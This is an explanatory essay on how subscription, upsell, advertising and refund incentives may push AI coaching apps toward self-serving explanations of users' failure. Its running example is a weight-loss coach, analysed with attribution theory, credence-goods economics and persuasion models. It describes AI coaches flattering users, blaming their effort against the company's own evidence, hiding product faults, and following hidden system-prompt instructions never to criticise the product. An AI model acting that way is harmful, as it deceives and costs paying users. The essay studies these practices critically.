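# How commercial incentives shape what AI products tell users who are not making progress

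## What makes an explanation of failure self-serving

Many apps now sell coaching that people used to buy from other people, in areas such as exercise, languages, mathematics, saving and debt. A growing number use language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, to write a new reply to each user. Many users make no progress, and the app often offers a reason. The company that owns the app has a financial interest in which reason it gives, because some reasons encourage customers to keep paying and others encourage them to ask for a refund. Psychologists, who have studied how people explain failure since the 1950s, can help determine whether products slant their explanations to suit the company, as can economists, computer scientists and lawyers.

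Take a person who pays $15 a month for an AI weight-loss coach. The user photographs each meal, the app estimates the calories, and a message from the coach arrives every morning. After eight weeks and two payments the user weighs what they weighed at the start, and types a question: why is this not working? The reply could be any of these:

- You logged too few of your meals.
- Plateaus are normal at this stage.
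- You picked a hard goal.
- Our calorie estimates are unreliable for the food you eat.
- The premium plan would help.
- You are doing great.

Poor logging, a plateau, a hard goal and a bad calorie estimate could all be real causes, and several could apply at once. The premium plan is an upsell, a more expensive plan offered as the solution without explaining the lack of progress. The praise doesn't explain it either.

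### How people account for failure

Psychologists call the cause that someone gives for an outcome an attribution. In 1958, the psychologist Fritz Heider argued that people look for such causes either in the person or in the person's surroundings. *An Attributional Theory of Achievement Motivation and Emotion* (Weiner, 1985) built on that distinction to explain how failure affects someone's hopes and feelings. Weiner and colleagues had earlier identified the four main causes people give for how they did at school or at work: effort, ability, task difficulty, and luck.

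These causes differ in locus, stability and controllability. Locus is Heider's distinction between causes inside the person and causes outside. Stability is whether the cause will still be there next time. A rower who crosses a lake easily may credit the lake's narrowness, which is permanent, or the wind, which can change. Controllability is whether anyone can change the cause at will. A student who was exhausted and a student who did not bother both failed for internal, temporary reasons, but only the second could have chosen otherwise.

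Weiner ties each dimension to a consequence. People who attribute a failure to something lasting expect to fail again, while those who blame something temporary stay hopeful. Failure lowers self-esteem when people attribute it to an internal cause, but not when they attribute it to an external one. Failure through lack of effort tends to bring guilt, which moves people to try again, while failure through lack of ability brings shame, which makes them withdraw. People usually get angry if somebody else could have prevented the failure. Weiner acknowledges that much of the evidence came from students imagining exam results, that the data could be interpreted in other ways, and that a person can skip the work without feeling guilty.

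Under this theory, the weight-loss message "You logged too few of your meals" is an effort explanation, which claims that a user failed to progress because they did too little or did not follow the plan. The cause it gives is internal, temporary and under the user's control, so the message should produce some guilt and a fair amount of hope. A person who feels that way will probably pay for a third month. But people often see effort as a fixed trait, with labels like "lazy" and "industrious", an objection Weiner raised against the original scheme. A user who reads about missing logs every morning for two months may conclude that they are lazy, and quit.

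### The cause missing from the list

The four causes (effort, ability, task difficulty and luck) do not include the product a person is using. That omission made sense in education, where the theory developed, because a student has not paid for an exam to work. In Weiner's table of the leading explanations for success in ten studies, a teacher's ability made the top four only once, among a group of advantaged students. Researchers who apply the scheme to AI have kept the omission. *Talent or Luck?* (Raj, Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) asked language models why a named person had failed at something and allowed only these four causes as answers, with no option for a bad textbook or a broken tool.

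The list needs a fifth entry for faults in the product. A faulty product lies outside the user, as task difficulty does, but it is a different kind of cause. Losing weight is hard with any app, whereas a bad calorie estimate is a fault in one app, which the user has paid for and the maker could correct. Strategy raises a similar problem. Weiner observes that a student may fail through poor strategy as well as idleness, and that nobody uses a bad strategy on purpose. The student in that example chose the strategy, but a coach's customer has bought one from someone else, so if the plan was bad, the fault lies with the product.

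| Cause | In the weight-loss case | Locus | Stability | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | The user skips logging or ignores the plan | Inside the user | Usually temporary | The user |
| Ability | The user's body makes weight loss unusually hard | Inside the user | Lasting | Nobody, or only slowly |
| Difficulty | The target is ambitious for anyone | Outside | Lasting while the target stands | The user, by choosing another target |
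| Luck | Eight weeks full of weddings and holidays | Outside | Temporary | Nobody |
| Product | The calorie estimates or the plan are wrong | Outside | Lasting until someone repairs it | The company |

The bottom row is bad for a seller because customers are likely to be angry about a fault the company could have prevented, and they have no reason to stay if the fault will persist. Weiner cites a 1984 study by the consumer researcher Valerie Folkes in which customers who traced a product's failure to a lasting cause, such as a bad company, wanted their money back, while those who traced it to a passing cause, such as a bad shipment, preferred an exchange. *Effects of product failure severity and locus of causality* (2016) reports an experiment in which 366 consumers rated a brand lowest when the brand had caused the failure, higher when a natural disaster had, and highest when the consumer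 had. A company therefore has most reason to avoid a product explanation, the claim that the user failed because the product was inaccurate, unsuitable or ineffective, though how strong that reason is depends on how the company earns its money.

### The self-serving bias in people

Psychologists have argued for half a century about the self-serving bias, the tendency to take credit for successes and blame circumstances for failures. Dale Miller and Michael Ross reviewed the research in 1975 and found some evidence that people take credit for success but very little that they deflect blame for failure. They also suggested that people might take credit without any wish to protect their egos, because they expect their actions to succeed and so see success as their own doing. Mullen and Riordan (1988), in *Self‐Serving Attributions For Performance In Naturalistic Settings*, later pooled studies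 of sport and found a moderate bias in explanations based on ability, but only a small one in those based on effort, difficulty and luck.

Psychotherapists are a closer comparison than athletes because, like coaches, they explain someone else's results. In *Patients' and Therapists' Experiences of Standardized Group Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, an interview study, therapists often mentioned a lack of motivation when asked why particular patients had not benefited. This doesn't prove bias, since some patients surely did lack motivation. Murdock and colleagues (2010) tried to isolate the bias by giving therapists written cases of clients who had quit, described either as the therapist's own client or as a colleague's. Therapists blamed the client more when the client was described as their own. Dandachi‐FitzGerald, Meijs and colleagues (2021), in *No self‐serving bias in therapists' evaluations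 of clients' premature treatment termination*, repeated the experiment as closely as they could with 91 Dutch-speaking psychologists and psychotherapists and did not find the overall effect. Only therapists with a strong need for certainty were less willing to blame the therapist when the client was their own. The evidence is therefore too mixed to assume that a helper with something to protect will shift the blame.

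There is less evidence on sellers, but it is more directly relevant. In *Buyers' and Sellers' Explanations for Product Failure* (1986), Folkes and Kotsos asked both groups to read descriptions of a product failure and explain it. Sellers explaining failures of products they offered blamed the product less often than consumers did. Part of this gap was associated with different estimates of how often the product fails, so the sellers may have been reasoning from different information, not just defending their products.

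Users sometimes blame themselves for a lack of progress, even though the self-serving bias would lead them to blame the product. In *The self-directed patient in guided internet-delivered CBT*, an interview study of people who took a course of cognitive behavioural therapy online, several participants attributed their trouble keeping up to procrastination or weak self-discipline. One said the programme allowed "a bit too much freedom" and then blamed their own "messy brain". *Online service failure, consumer attributions and expectations* reports an experiment on banking and airline services in which customers blamed themselves more for a failure when they had dealt with the company online. Users who are inclined to blame themselves may not object when an app tells them they did too little, whether or not the claim is true.

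### Two conditions

For an AI coach, a self-serving explanation is best defined as one that departs from what the company's own evidence supports in a way that favours the company. This definition leaves out psychological motives because the software has no self-esteem to protect.

The evidence condition depends on what the company holds: the user's logs and weigh-ins, other users' results, and any tests of its own accuracy. Suppose the user logged every meal on 50 of 56 days, and the company's tests show that its photo estimates run 400 calories a day too low on home cooking. A plan that aims for a deficit of 400 calories a day would then produce no deficit, even for a user who followed it perfectly. Telling this user "You logged too few of your meals" would contradict that evidence. If the user had logged every meal on only 9 of the 56 days and the estimates were accurate, the same explanation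 would be well supported.

Judging an explanation against the company's evidence, rather than the truth, means that an honest mistake does not count as self-serving. A company that never tests its calorie estimates will never hold evidence against them, but this gives it less of a loophole than it seems to. Without tests, the company cannot rule out its product as the cause of a user's lack of progress, so its evidence supports only "we do not know". Confidently blaming the user's effort departs from that evidence too.

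The evidence often points to several causes. If missed meals and bad estimates each appear from the logs to explain about half of the shortfall, a message that mentions only missed meals is accurate but one-sided. Any short reply has to leave something out, so one such message proves little, but brevity would be unlikely to explain ten thousand messages that all omit the bad estimates.

An explanation meets the benefit condition if it leaves the company better off than the message that the evidence supported would have. The obvious way to gain is to blame the customer, but companies can also gain by accepting blame. Salancik and Meindl studied the reasons that chief executives gave in annual reports over 18 years and found that managements of unstable firms claimed responsibility for both bad and good results more than managements of stable firms did. They interpreted this as an attempt to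 look in control. A weight-loss app could do the same by telling users "our estimates were off last month, and we have fixed them" when the company knows that the fix did not work. The upsell is somewhat similar, because the company partly admits that the basic plan falls short and then charges more for a better one.

The definition leaves out intention because outsiders can rarely establish it. Tsang (2002), in *Self‐Serving Attributions in Corporate Annual Reports*, repeated an American study by Bettman and Weitz and found the familiar self-serving pattern in the letters to shareholders of 208 annual reports from Singapore. Tsang noted that the American data could not settle whether executives were protecting themselves or reporting events as they saw them. A user who keeps paying for a faulty calorie counter loses the same $15 whether or not the company believes its own explanation.

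### Hard cases

Telling users that they failed for lack of effort can be true and still make the company money. Suppose a user logs meals on 9 of 56 days, the app reminds them to log more, and they renew. The reminder is not self-serving, because it fits the evidence, and a definition that condemned it would also condemn good coaching. However, poor logging leaves the company with little data about the user's meals, so the company cannot conclude from it that the user overate. The product may also have caused the lack of effort. If the company knows that most users abandon the photo log in week three because it is tedious, then "you stopped logging" is true but omits what the company knows about why users stop.

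A false explanation can be kind and still be self-serving. Weiner reports that people who turn down a date tend to say they are ill when the real reason is the other person's personality, and that children as young as five understand why. An AI coach could similarly spare a user's feelings by saying "plateaus are normal" when the user's logs show steady overeating. That explanation meets both conditions for being self-serving, because it contradicts the evidence and keeps the user subscribed. If the coach instead said "this method just doesn't suit everyone" and the user left, the explanation would also be a kind falsehood, but it would not be self-serving because it would lose the company money.

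Praise is harder to classify, since "you are doing great" gives no cause. But a user who believes that things are going well has nothing to explain and no reason to check the calorie estimates. Researchers call a language model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the cost of accuracy sycophancy. Sycophantic praise after eight weeks without progress helps the company in the same way as a false explanation would, so it makes sense to count it as one when the praise concerns progress. Praise for a 50-day logging streak is different, provided that the streak is real and the message does not present it as weight loss.

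An app that never comments on anybody's progress explains nothing, so its silence is not really a self-serving explanation, though the company may still be hiding a defect. *Attribution Locus and the Timeliness of Long-lived Asset Write-downs* (2025) cites a finding by Schloetzer and colleagues that firms are less likely to disclose a bad event when outsiders would probably blame the firm for it. Selective silence is different, because an app that comments freely on logging, goals and plateaus but never on its own accuracy leaves users to infer that accuracy is not the problem.

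### When an explanation becomes a dark pattern

Designers use the term "dark pattern" for a design that steers users into choices that benefit the company and that users would not otherwise make. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) traces the concept to Brignull and Darlo in 2010 and summarises later counts. Mathur and colleagues (2019) found thousands of instances across 11,000 shopping websites, and Di Geronimo and colleagues (2020) found at least one in 95% of 240 popular mobile apps, with an average of more than seven per app.

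A dark pattern, by definition, influences a user's choice, but many explanations of failure are not tied to one. A misleading remark about plateaus may be self-serving without being a dark pattern if the user isn't deciding anything at the time. The same remark is both if it appears on the cancellation screen and persuades a user to stay who would have left if given an honest explanation. The premium offer is the easiest case to classify because the explanation and the offer to buy appear in the same message.

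A dark pattern can also contain nothing false. Kran and colleagues mention confirmshaming as a likely temptation for products that push subscriptions. In confirmshaming, a designer words the option to decline so that choosing it feels shameful. A button that reads "No thanks, I'll give up on my health" does not misstate the cause of the user's failure. It works by making the user feel guilty, an emotion that Weiner links to failures of effort, and it would work just as well on a user whose logs really are empty.

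### How the words reach the user

A weight-loss app can produce its morning message in several ways, and the method affects where a slant could enter and who could find it. With fixed text, an employee writes "Plateaus are normal!" once and the app shows it to everyone in week eight, whatever the scale reads. With rules, staff write several messages and attach a condition to each, such as showing the reminder about logging if the user logged fewer than four days this week and lost less than 200 grams. Such an app can only give reasons that somebody wrote beforehand, so if nobody wrote a message about faulty calorie estimates, no user will see one, however bad the estimates become.

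When a user asks a question, the app sends the language model a system prompt, some of the user's records and the question. The system prompt contains the operator's standing instructions, which the user normally does not see. It may include instructions to keep users motivated and never to criticise the product. The records may include the user's missed logs but omit the error rate of the app's calorie estimates, which leaves the model little basis for attributing the lack of progress to the product, even if the system prompt is neutral. Bias may also come from the model's training, since a company that licenses a model also gets any habits of flattery or blame it learned there.

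If an app chooses its messages by a fixed rule, an outsider can work out the rule by entering different logs and noting which message comes back. A language model's wording varies from one reply to the next, so an outsider would have to collect many replies and count the causes they give to find a bias. Even that would not show where the bias came from. Kran and colleagues say they could not systematically test the effect of the system prompts in commercial chatbots because companies keep those prompts private. The company's own staff may not know the source of a bias either. An instruction as harmless as "be encouraging" could make thousands of replies less likely to blame the product, without anyone at the company intending it.

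## Why a seller gains from some explanations more than others

A slanted explanation earns a company money only if users cannot easily check it and believing it makes them more likely to pay. Economists have studied both conditions for decades, mostly by looking at car repair shops, doctors' offices and gyms.

### Why users cannot check the reason

*Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud* (Darby and Karni, 1973) introduced the term "credence goods" for products, such as car repairs, where the seller knows better than the customer what the customer needs. A shopper can inspect a coat before buying it, and a diner learns whether a wine is good by drinking it, but a car owner may never learn whether a repair was necessary, because only the mechanic knew what was wrong.

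*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) describes three ways a seller can exploit knowing more than the customer about what the customer needs. A mechanic can undertreat by doing a cheap repair when the car needed an expensive one, overtreat by replacing an engine that only needed adjusting, or overcharge by billing for parts that were never installed. A coaching app can do all three. It undertreats if it sends a standard diet plan to someone whose medication causes weight gain, overtreats if it sells the premium plan to a user who only needed to start logging lunch, and overcharges if it bills for a "personal" plan that every customer receives.

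Customers of ordinary credence goods have some reason to worry about being sold services they don't need. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. They also cite an estimate from a US government survey that more than half of car repairs were unnecessary.

Poor work is harder to detect in coaching than in car repair. In many of the models that Dulleck and Kerschbamer review, the right repair always fixes the car, so if the car still won't start, the customer knows the mechanic skimped. A diet also needs the user's cooperation. If the user hasn't lost weight after eight weeks, the plan may have been bad or the user may have ignored a good one. The business that sold the plan is best placed to know which, so the user depends on it for the diagnosis as well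 as the treatment.

A user could check a photo calorie counter's estimates by weighing every ingredient for a week, but people pay for the app to avoid that work. Weighing their food also wouldn't show them how other users did on the same plan.

### Customers who overrate their future effort

An explanation that blames a lack of effort can keep people paying because they expect to try harder next month. Gyms have long profited from that expectation. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (DellaVigna and Malmendier, 2006) used three years of billing and attendance records for 7,752 members of three New England health clubs. Members who chose a monthly contract at more than $70 went about 4.3 times a month, so they paid over $17 a visit, when a ten-visit pass would have cost $10 a visit. On average, they could have saved $600 of the roughly $1,400 they paid the club over their membership.

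Part of the reason is that users overestimated how often they would go. They predicted 9.50 visits a month, while actual attendance was 4.17. On average, monthly members cancelled 2.31 full months after their last visit, and those without a subsidy paid $187 for that time. Monthly members paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, yet they were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year.

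DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation. They simulated a member who gives future benefits only 70% of the weight of immediate ones without realising it. That member puts off cancelling for over 60 days, about as long as real members did. A member who knew about the weakness would delay for less than 15 days, even if the weakness were considerably worse. Pressure from sales staff could account for most of the other findings, since flat-rate contracts are more profitable for the clubs, but it does not explain why users' forecasts were so inaccurate.

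A later experiment with 836 new gym members found a similar gap. The members predicted three visits a week on average but were making one after eight weeks, according to Quartz's *The surefire way to motivate yourself to go to the gym*. Gift cards for attending made no significant difference.

A gym can collect its fees without commenting on anyone's progress, but a coaching app does comment, and what it says can support or undermine the user's forecast. A user who is told "You logged too few of your meals" can imagine a better month with perfect logging, while one who is told "Our calorie estimates are unreliable for the food you eat" can only imagine another bad month.

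In *If at First You Don't Succeed* (2002), the psychologists Janet Polivy and Peter Herman describe the cycle that can follow as the false-hope syndrome. People expect change to be faster, easier and more rewarding than it is, fail, and then try again. According to the summary in *Psychological Self-Help*, they analyse why they failed before deciding to try again. If they settle on a cause they can fix, such as missed logs, the next attempt looks promising, and for a subscriber it also means another payment.

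The evidence for the syndrome is mixed. In a randomised experiment, *Effects of resolving to change one's own behavior* (2009), people who resolved to exercise more began with inflated expectations and then fell short of them, as the theory predicts. But *"False" hope* (2002), a review of psychologists' criticisms of such hopes, concluded that the available evidence supported none of them. Whether or not the hope harms people, a company can profit from it as long as the user makes the next attempt with the same product. Someone who concludes that they picked the wrong diet may be just as hopeful but switch to a competitor.

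### Stories about data the user already has

The weight-loss user can see the scale, so the company cannot hide the result, but it can still offer an interpretation. *Using Models to Persuade* (Schwartzstein and Sunderam, 2019) presents a mathematical theory of this kind of persuasion. Both sides see the same data, and the persuader offers an explanation of what the data mean. The listener adopts that explanation if it makes the data more probable than their own view does.

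Their main example is an entrepreneur whose first two companies failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor who gives all five equal weight estimates a 57% chance that the sixth will succeed. The entrepreneur's backer says that something changed after the second failure, so only the last three count, which raises the estimate to 80%. Even if the investor's original view was correct, the investor adopts the backer's false story because it makes the record more probable, at 8.3% against 1.7%. The story fits better because the backer saw the record before choosing which companies to count.

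The same calculation works for the weight-loss app, using invented numbers. The user starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the product works for people like them. They believe that eight flat weeks have a 10% chance of happening if it works and a 60% chance if it doesn't. The fit of any story is the overall probability it gives to what happened:

fit = P(works) × P(flat if it works) + P(does not work) × P(flat if it does not work)

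For the user's own view, this is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.60 = 0.35. The case where the product works contributes 0.05 of that, so the user's belief that it works falls to 0.05 / 0.35, or 14%. If a working product is worth $40 a month to this user, another month is now worth $5.71 on average. That is less than the $15 price, so the user should cancel.

The coach then says that the app works only with full logging. If that is right, a user with patchy logs would probably see no change even from a good product, so the chance of eight flat weeks with a working product rises from 10% to 70%. The fit rises to 0.65, the user accepts the explanation, and their belief that the product works recovers to 54%. Another month is now worth $21.54, and the user keeps paying. The table also shows two other explanations the coach could have given.

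| Explanation | Chance of flat weeks if the product works | Chance if it does not | Fit | Belief that it works | Worth of another month |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user's own view | 10% | 60% | 0.35 | 14% | $5.71 |
| "It works only with full logging" | 70% | 60% | 0.65 | 54% | $21.54 |
| "Plateaus are normal" | 50% | 60% | 0.55 | 45% | $18.18 |
| "Our estimates are wrong for your food" | 10% | 90% | 0.50 | 10% | $4.00 |

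The product explanation fits better than the user's original view, so a user who heard only that explanation would accept it and leave. But the logging story fits better still. Even if a faulty product made flat weeks certain, the product explanation's fit would reach only 0.55. Suppose a friend discovers that the calorie estimates really are wrong and tells the user. Under this theory, the user would still believe the logging story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam find that this happens most easily when the true explanation makes the data look surprising, for example because the outcomes are very random. Body weight varies from day to day for reasons unrelated to fat, so a persuader has plenty of randomness to explain.

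The theory also implies that no story can raise a listener's belief above their starting belief divided by the fit of their own view. For the hopeful user above, that ceiling is over 100%, so it has no effect. A sceptic who began with a 20% belief has a ceiling of 40%, and the logging story raises their belief only to 23%. Another month is then worth about $9 to them, so they cancel. Effort explanations should therefore work best on customers who had high hopes when they signed up, which is also when a company's advertising reaches them.

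The $21.54 figure assumes that the user will log every meal next month. If they think there is only a 60% chance of that, the month is worth $12.92 to them and they should leave. The break-even chance is about 70%. The gym members who expected to go more than twice as often as they did would easily have been confident enough to stay. So the company needs the user both to accept the explanation of last month and to be overconfident about the next one.

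A persuader has fewer options when the data allow only one reading. A user who logged on all 56 days can't easily believe that poor logging was the problem, but a user who logged on 50 might accept that the six missed days explain the lack of progress. Schwartzstein and Sunderam also show that a persuader does better with private messages, because a story that fits one listener's data may fit another's badly. An advertisement has to give everyone the same story, but a language model with access to each user's records can blame the logs when they are patchy, weekends when the logs are complete, and a plateau when the user has done everything right.

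Users may be misled even when they remember that the speaker has something to sell. Schwartzstein and Sunderam's basic theory assumes that listeners ignore the persuader's motives, but they also tried a version in which listeners demand that a biased source's explanation fit the data better. Misleading persuasion still worked, and listeners learned less from all data, including informative data. *Causal Persuasion* (2026) covers listeners who begin with no explanation and a persuader who knows every relevant factor and can choose which ones to mention. A wary listener accepts a causal claim only when the data rule out the alternatives, including that the supposed effect is the cause. That would be a sensible worry about calorie logs, since a lack of results may well lead people to stop logging.

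People behave roughly as the theory predicts. Barron and Fries (2024), in *Narrative Persuasion*, showed pairs of participants the same ten-year record of a company's successes and failures, during which the chief executive had changed once. One participant, the adviser, gave the other, the investor, an account of when the change had happened and how good each executive was. Some advisers earned more if the investor became optimistic, some if the investor became pessimistic, and some if the investor was accurate. Investors' estimates moved in the direction their advisers wanted, and they moved further when the adviser's account fitted the record better. When investors had to choose between an adviser's account and the true one, they chose the adviser's 49% of the time.

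Barron and Fries also tried three ways of protecting investors: telling them how the adviser was paid, giving them a nudge, and giving them private information. None brought the average investor closer to the truth. *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) found that a chatbot promoting the worse of two funds was just as persuasive when participants knew that a bank stood to gain. However, investors in these studies had no personal stake in explaining the past. Someone explaining why they haven't lost weight knows things about the past eight weeks that no adviser does. This could make them harder to persuade, or easier if they already feel guilty.

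### Choosing an explanation for a model's output

Computer scientists have found the same freedom to choose among explanations in machine learning. Many models are too complicated for anyone to read, so engineers use a second method to produce a simple explanation of what the model did. Often several simple explanations match the model's output about equally well. Suppose a model predicts which users will lose weight and gives low scores mostly to people who log little. If those people are also largely the ones who cook at home, "low scores come from poor logging" and "low scores come from home cooking" will both reproduce most of the model's predictions. The model's owner decides whether to show the first explanation, which points to the user, or the second, which points to a weakness in the photo estimates.

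Aïvodji and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed how an owner could exploit this. They took models that made unfair decisions and had a program search for short lists of rules that imitated each model. Some of these lists matched the model's decisions closely while looking much fairer than the model was. An owner could publish one as an honest account of the system, and an outsider who saw only the list would have trouble objecting, because it does predict what the model does.

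*Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve Their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt et al., 2022) argues that better methods will not solve the problem when the person giving an explanation and the person receiving it have opposed interests. According to the paper, realistic cases are too ambiguous, and whoever controls the method can always exploit that ambiguity. Goethals and colleagues (2023) later catalogued the strategies that person can use, which include altering the model, altering its data and picking the most convenient explanation.

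Chromik and colleagues (2019) linked explanations to dark patterns, arguing that companies could design explanations to mislead, or make them so tiresome to reach that users give up. They were warning about possible designs and did not count real ones. This research also concerns explanations of a model, which can at least be compared with the model's output. When a coaching chatbot's morning message explains why a user did not lose weight, the claim is about the user's body and behaviour, and is even harder to test.

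### What each way of charging rewards

The explanation that earns a company the most depends on how it makes money. The predictions below are based only on incentives, and none of the studies above tested them.

| How the company earns | When a lack of progress costs it money | Explanation it should favour | Explanation it should avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription | When the user cancels | Effort, or a passing plateau | A faulty product, or a lasting limit in the user |
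| Upsell | When the user stays on the cheap plan | A limit of the basic plan | Anything the user could fix for nothing |
| Advertising | When the user stops opening the app | Praise, or a puzzle to come back for | Anything that settles the matter |
| Refund guarantee | When the user claims a refund | Effort, with records to prove it | A faulty product |
| Payment by result | Whenever there is no result | The true cause, if the company can fix it | A vague reason to keep waiting |

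When an active subscriber asks why nothing is changing, the company needs to give them a reason to stay, and saying that more effort will help is a good one. If a subscriber has not opened the app for a month, telling them they have stopped trying could remind them to cancel, so it may be more profitable to say nothing. The idle gym members who paid $187 before leaving would have paid their clubs less if a phone call had prompted them to cancel sooner.

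Of the business models discussed here, only the upsell rewards a company for criticising its own product, and only the cheaper version of it. "The basic plan can't adapt to your metabolism" should sell upgrades especially well, because a user who believes their body is unusual has a reason to buy a plan that adapts to it. Blaming a lack of effort, such as not logging lunch, would not help sell the upgrade, because the user can fix that without paying more.

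A company that funds its app through advertising has less stake in why users think they aren't progressing, because it earns money when they return. Blaming users may drive them away, since people avoid things that make them feel bad, so the company will probably lean towards praise and small daily discoveries. It might also favour explanations that match its advertisers' products, such as a lack of protein.

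Refund guarantees give a company a financial reason to attribute a user's lack of progress to lack of effort. If a company promises to return $120 to anyone who follows the plan for three months without losing weight, showing that a user skipped the plan saves it $120. Before the deadline, the company would rather say that it is too early to tell. After a claim arrives, it has an incentive to read the logs closely. The condition can be reasonable, because without one anybody could ignore the plan and collect the refund. But it turns a missed log from a prompt to improve into evidence in a later dispute over money.

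Payment by result comes closest to aligning the company's interests with the user's. A coach who earns $15 for each kilogram lost gains nothing from comforting a user whose weight stays the same, and has a reason to find out whether the estimates are wrong. But this arrangement can bias how the company explains success instead of how it explains failure. Dulleck and Kerschbamer consider a garage that customers pay only if the car runs afterwards. The garage will do enough to fix the car, but it can fix a minor fault and charge for a major one. A weight-loss company could similarly exaggerate how hard a case is to justify a higher fee, or take credit for weight the user would have lost anyway. It could also turn away people who are unlikely to succeed.

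### Flattery, reputation and competition

Users who are told they aren't trying hard enough may decide that they are lazy or incapable and quit. The company therefore has a reason to soften the message, or to praise users without explaining why they are not progressing. Such flattery is easier to sustain when users can't measure their own progress. Someone trying to lose weight can check "you are doing great" against a bathroom scale, but someone learning Spanish alone at home may rely on the app's own scores to know whether they are improving. Flattery is probably more common in products that also measure the user's progress.

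Cancellations also push companies towards honesty, though more with some customers than others. Suppose the user in the worked example accepts that incomplete logging explains the lack of progress, then logs every meal and still loses no weight. Incomplete logging can no longer explain the result, so flat weeks again have a 10% chance if the product works and 60% if it does not. The user's belief that the product works drops from 54% to 16%, and they cancel. The effort explanation gains the company one more renewal from this diligent customer. A customer who never quite manages full logging can accept the same explanation every month for a year, so a slanted effort explanation earns the most from the people least able to test it.

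Reputation would help if disappointed customers warned others. Economists have found that it works fairly well for goods whose quality becomes obvious with use, but it is weaker for credence goods. In Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), *The Economics of Credence Goods*, 936 people played sellers and buyers under 16 combinations of rules. Letting buyers recognise previous sellers had little effect on efficiency. Competition lowered prices and produced more trade, but sellers who were free to provide insufficient quality often did. Efficiency improved mainly when a liability rule obliged the seller to solve the buyer's problem. Buyers in the experiment could see only how a seller had treated them personally, so public reviews might work better, but a user who blames their failure on their own laziness has no complaint to post.

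Liability is difficult to apply to coaching because the outcome depends partly on the customer. A seller can promise that a car will run, but a company that promised weight loss would have to pay even when customers skipped their workouts. If it limited the promise to customers who followed the plan, the company and its customers would still argue about who had followed it.

A competitor has an incentive to tell users that the product failed them, but that message can be self-serving too, as in "calorie counting doesn't work, so try our fasting app." In Schwartzstein and Sunderam's theory, competition between persuaders doesn't necessarily lead people to the truth. Each persuader looks for a story that fits the past better, and a story in which everything that happened was to be expected leaves listeners with the beliefs they started with. If a user was initially 50% confident that the product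 works, returning to that belief after eight weeks without progress would be a mistake, and it would earn the company $15 a month.

The experimental evidence is a little more encouraging. Barron and Fries found that advisers made less biased claims when they had to compete with an account that fitted the record well. A friend or a consumer group with good data might restrain an app in the same way. Disclosing the software's aims could also help, although disclosing a conflict of interest did little in the experiments above. In *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty*, Erlei (2025) let sellers of a credence good hand their decisions to a language model and choose its objective. Sellers who chose to consider everyone's benefit drew business away from self-interested ones, but only when customers could see the objective. Commercial AI coaches keep the equivalent instructions in system prompts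 that customers cannot see.

### How message testing selects a slant

Companies can also slant their messages without intending to, through the way they test them. App developers commonly show each of two versions of a message to a random group of users and keep the one that does better. For a subscription app, that usually means the version with higher retention, the share of users who keep using or paying for the product.

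Suppose staff at a calorie-tracking app write two replies for users who have made no progress by week eight. One says "You logged too few of your meals" and the other says "Our calorie estimates may be wrong for your food." The app shows each reply to 5,000 users, of whom 60% have patchy logs and 40% have thorough ones. The logging message annoys some of the thorough loggers. Among users who see it, 70% of patchy loggers and 50% of thorough loggers renew, or 62% overall. Among users who see the message about estimates, 40% of both kinds renew. With groups of this size, chance alone moves the difference by about one percentage point, so a gap of three points would persuade most product managers, and the gap here is 22.

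The company now sends the logging message to everyone who stalls. Of the next 10,000 users who stall, 4,000 have logs that contradict it. The writers produced two plausible replies, the analysts measured renewals correctly, and the manager chose the reply that led to more renewals. Nobody lied, but they didn't check whether the message was accurate for each user. That would have meant comparing it with the user's logs and with the error rate of the calorie estimates, which may be another team's responsibility.

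Repeating the test makes the slant stronger. Staff take the winning message, write ten variations, and test those. If the versions that mention a possible fault in the app lose slightly more often, they drop out before the next round. An automated system that writes its own variations and shifts users towards the ones with the best retention can run hundreds of rounds without anyone reading the results. The company can test system prompts in the same way. "Be encouraging" might beat "state the most likely cause" by two points, and that instruction would then shape every later reply.

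Testing can also favour honesty, if honest messages retain more people over the period measured. A message that falsely blames a lack of effort wins a one-month test if diligent users renew once before giving up, but it could lose a six-month test once they have left and told their friends. Short tests are cheaper and faster, so companies have a practical reason to run tests that miss these later losses.

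A company could avoid the problem by using the evidence to decide which causes apply to each user and testing only the wording. In the example above, the 4,000 thorough loggers would then hear about the calorie estimates instead of being blamed. Their renewal rate would fall from 50% to 40%, so the company would lose 400 renewals, or $6,000 a month.

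## Experiments on how people react to being told why they failed

In that example, the product falsely told 4,000 thorough loggers that they had logged too few meals. The company could argue that the message keeps people trying, and that people who keep trying are better off than those who give up. Psychologists have tested for fifty years whether people do better after attributing a failure to their own lack of effort. Sometimes they do, but few of the experiments involved people who had paid for a faulty product.

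### Training people to blame their effort

*The Role of Expectations and Attributions in the Alleviation of Learned Helplessness* (1975) describes the psychologist Carol Dweck's experiment with 12 children whose schoolwork tended to get much worse after they failed. Over 25 sessions, half of them did arithmetic at which they always succeeded. The other half occasionally missed a target Dweck had set too high, and then heard that they should have tried harder. After later meeting problems they couldn't solve, the children who had always succeeded did as badly as they had before the training, while the others kept up their performance or improved it. Dweck had arranged the failures, so the explanation was barely true, but it seems to have helped the children anyway.

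Later researchers developed this into attributional retraining, a short course that teaches students to attribute poor marks to causes they can control, such as effort and study strategy. *Attribution-based motivation treatment efficacy in an online learning environment* (Hamm, Perry and colleagues, 2017) cites a meta-analysis that pooled the results of earlier studies and found a typical benefit of 0.54 standard deviations. That would move an average student ahead of about 70% of the students who didn't take the course.

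Their own trial found a smaller effect. They randomly assigned 806 first-year students in western Canada to an hour of either retraining or stress management, both online. Among students who rarely connected new material with what they already knew, the retraining group averaged 77% on a test five months later, compared with 73% for the stress-management group. That gap is 0.39 standard deviations, but it is based on only 126 students. An analysis of the whole sample put the effect on such students at 0.25. Students who did make those connections gained nothing from the retraining.

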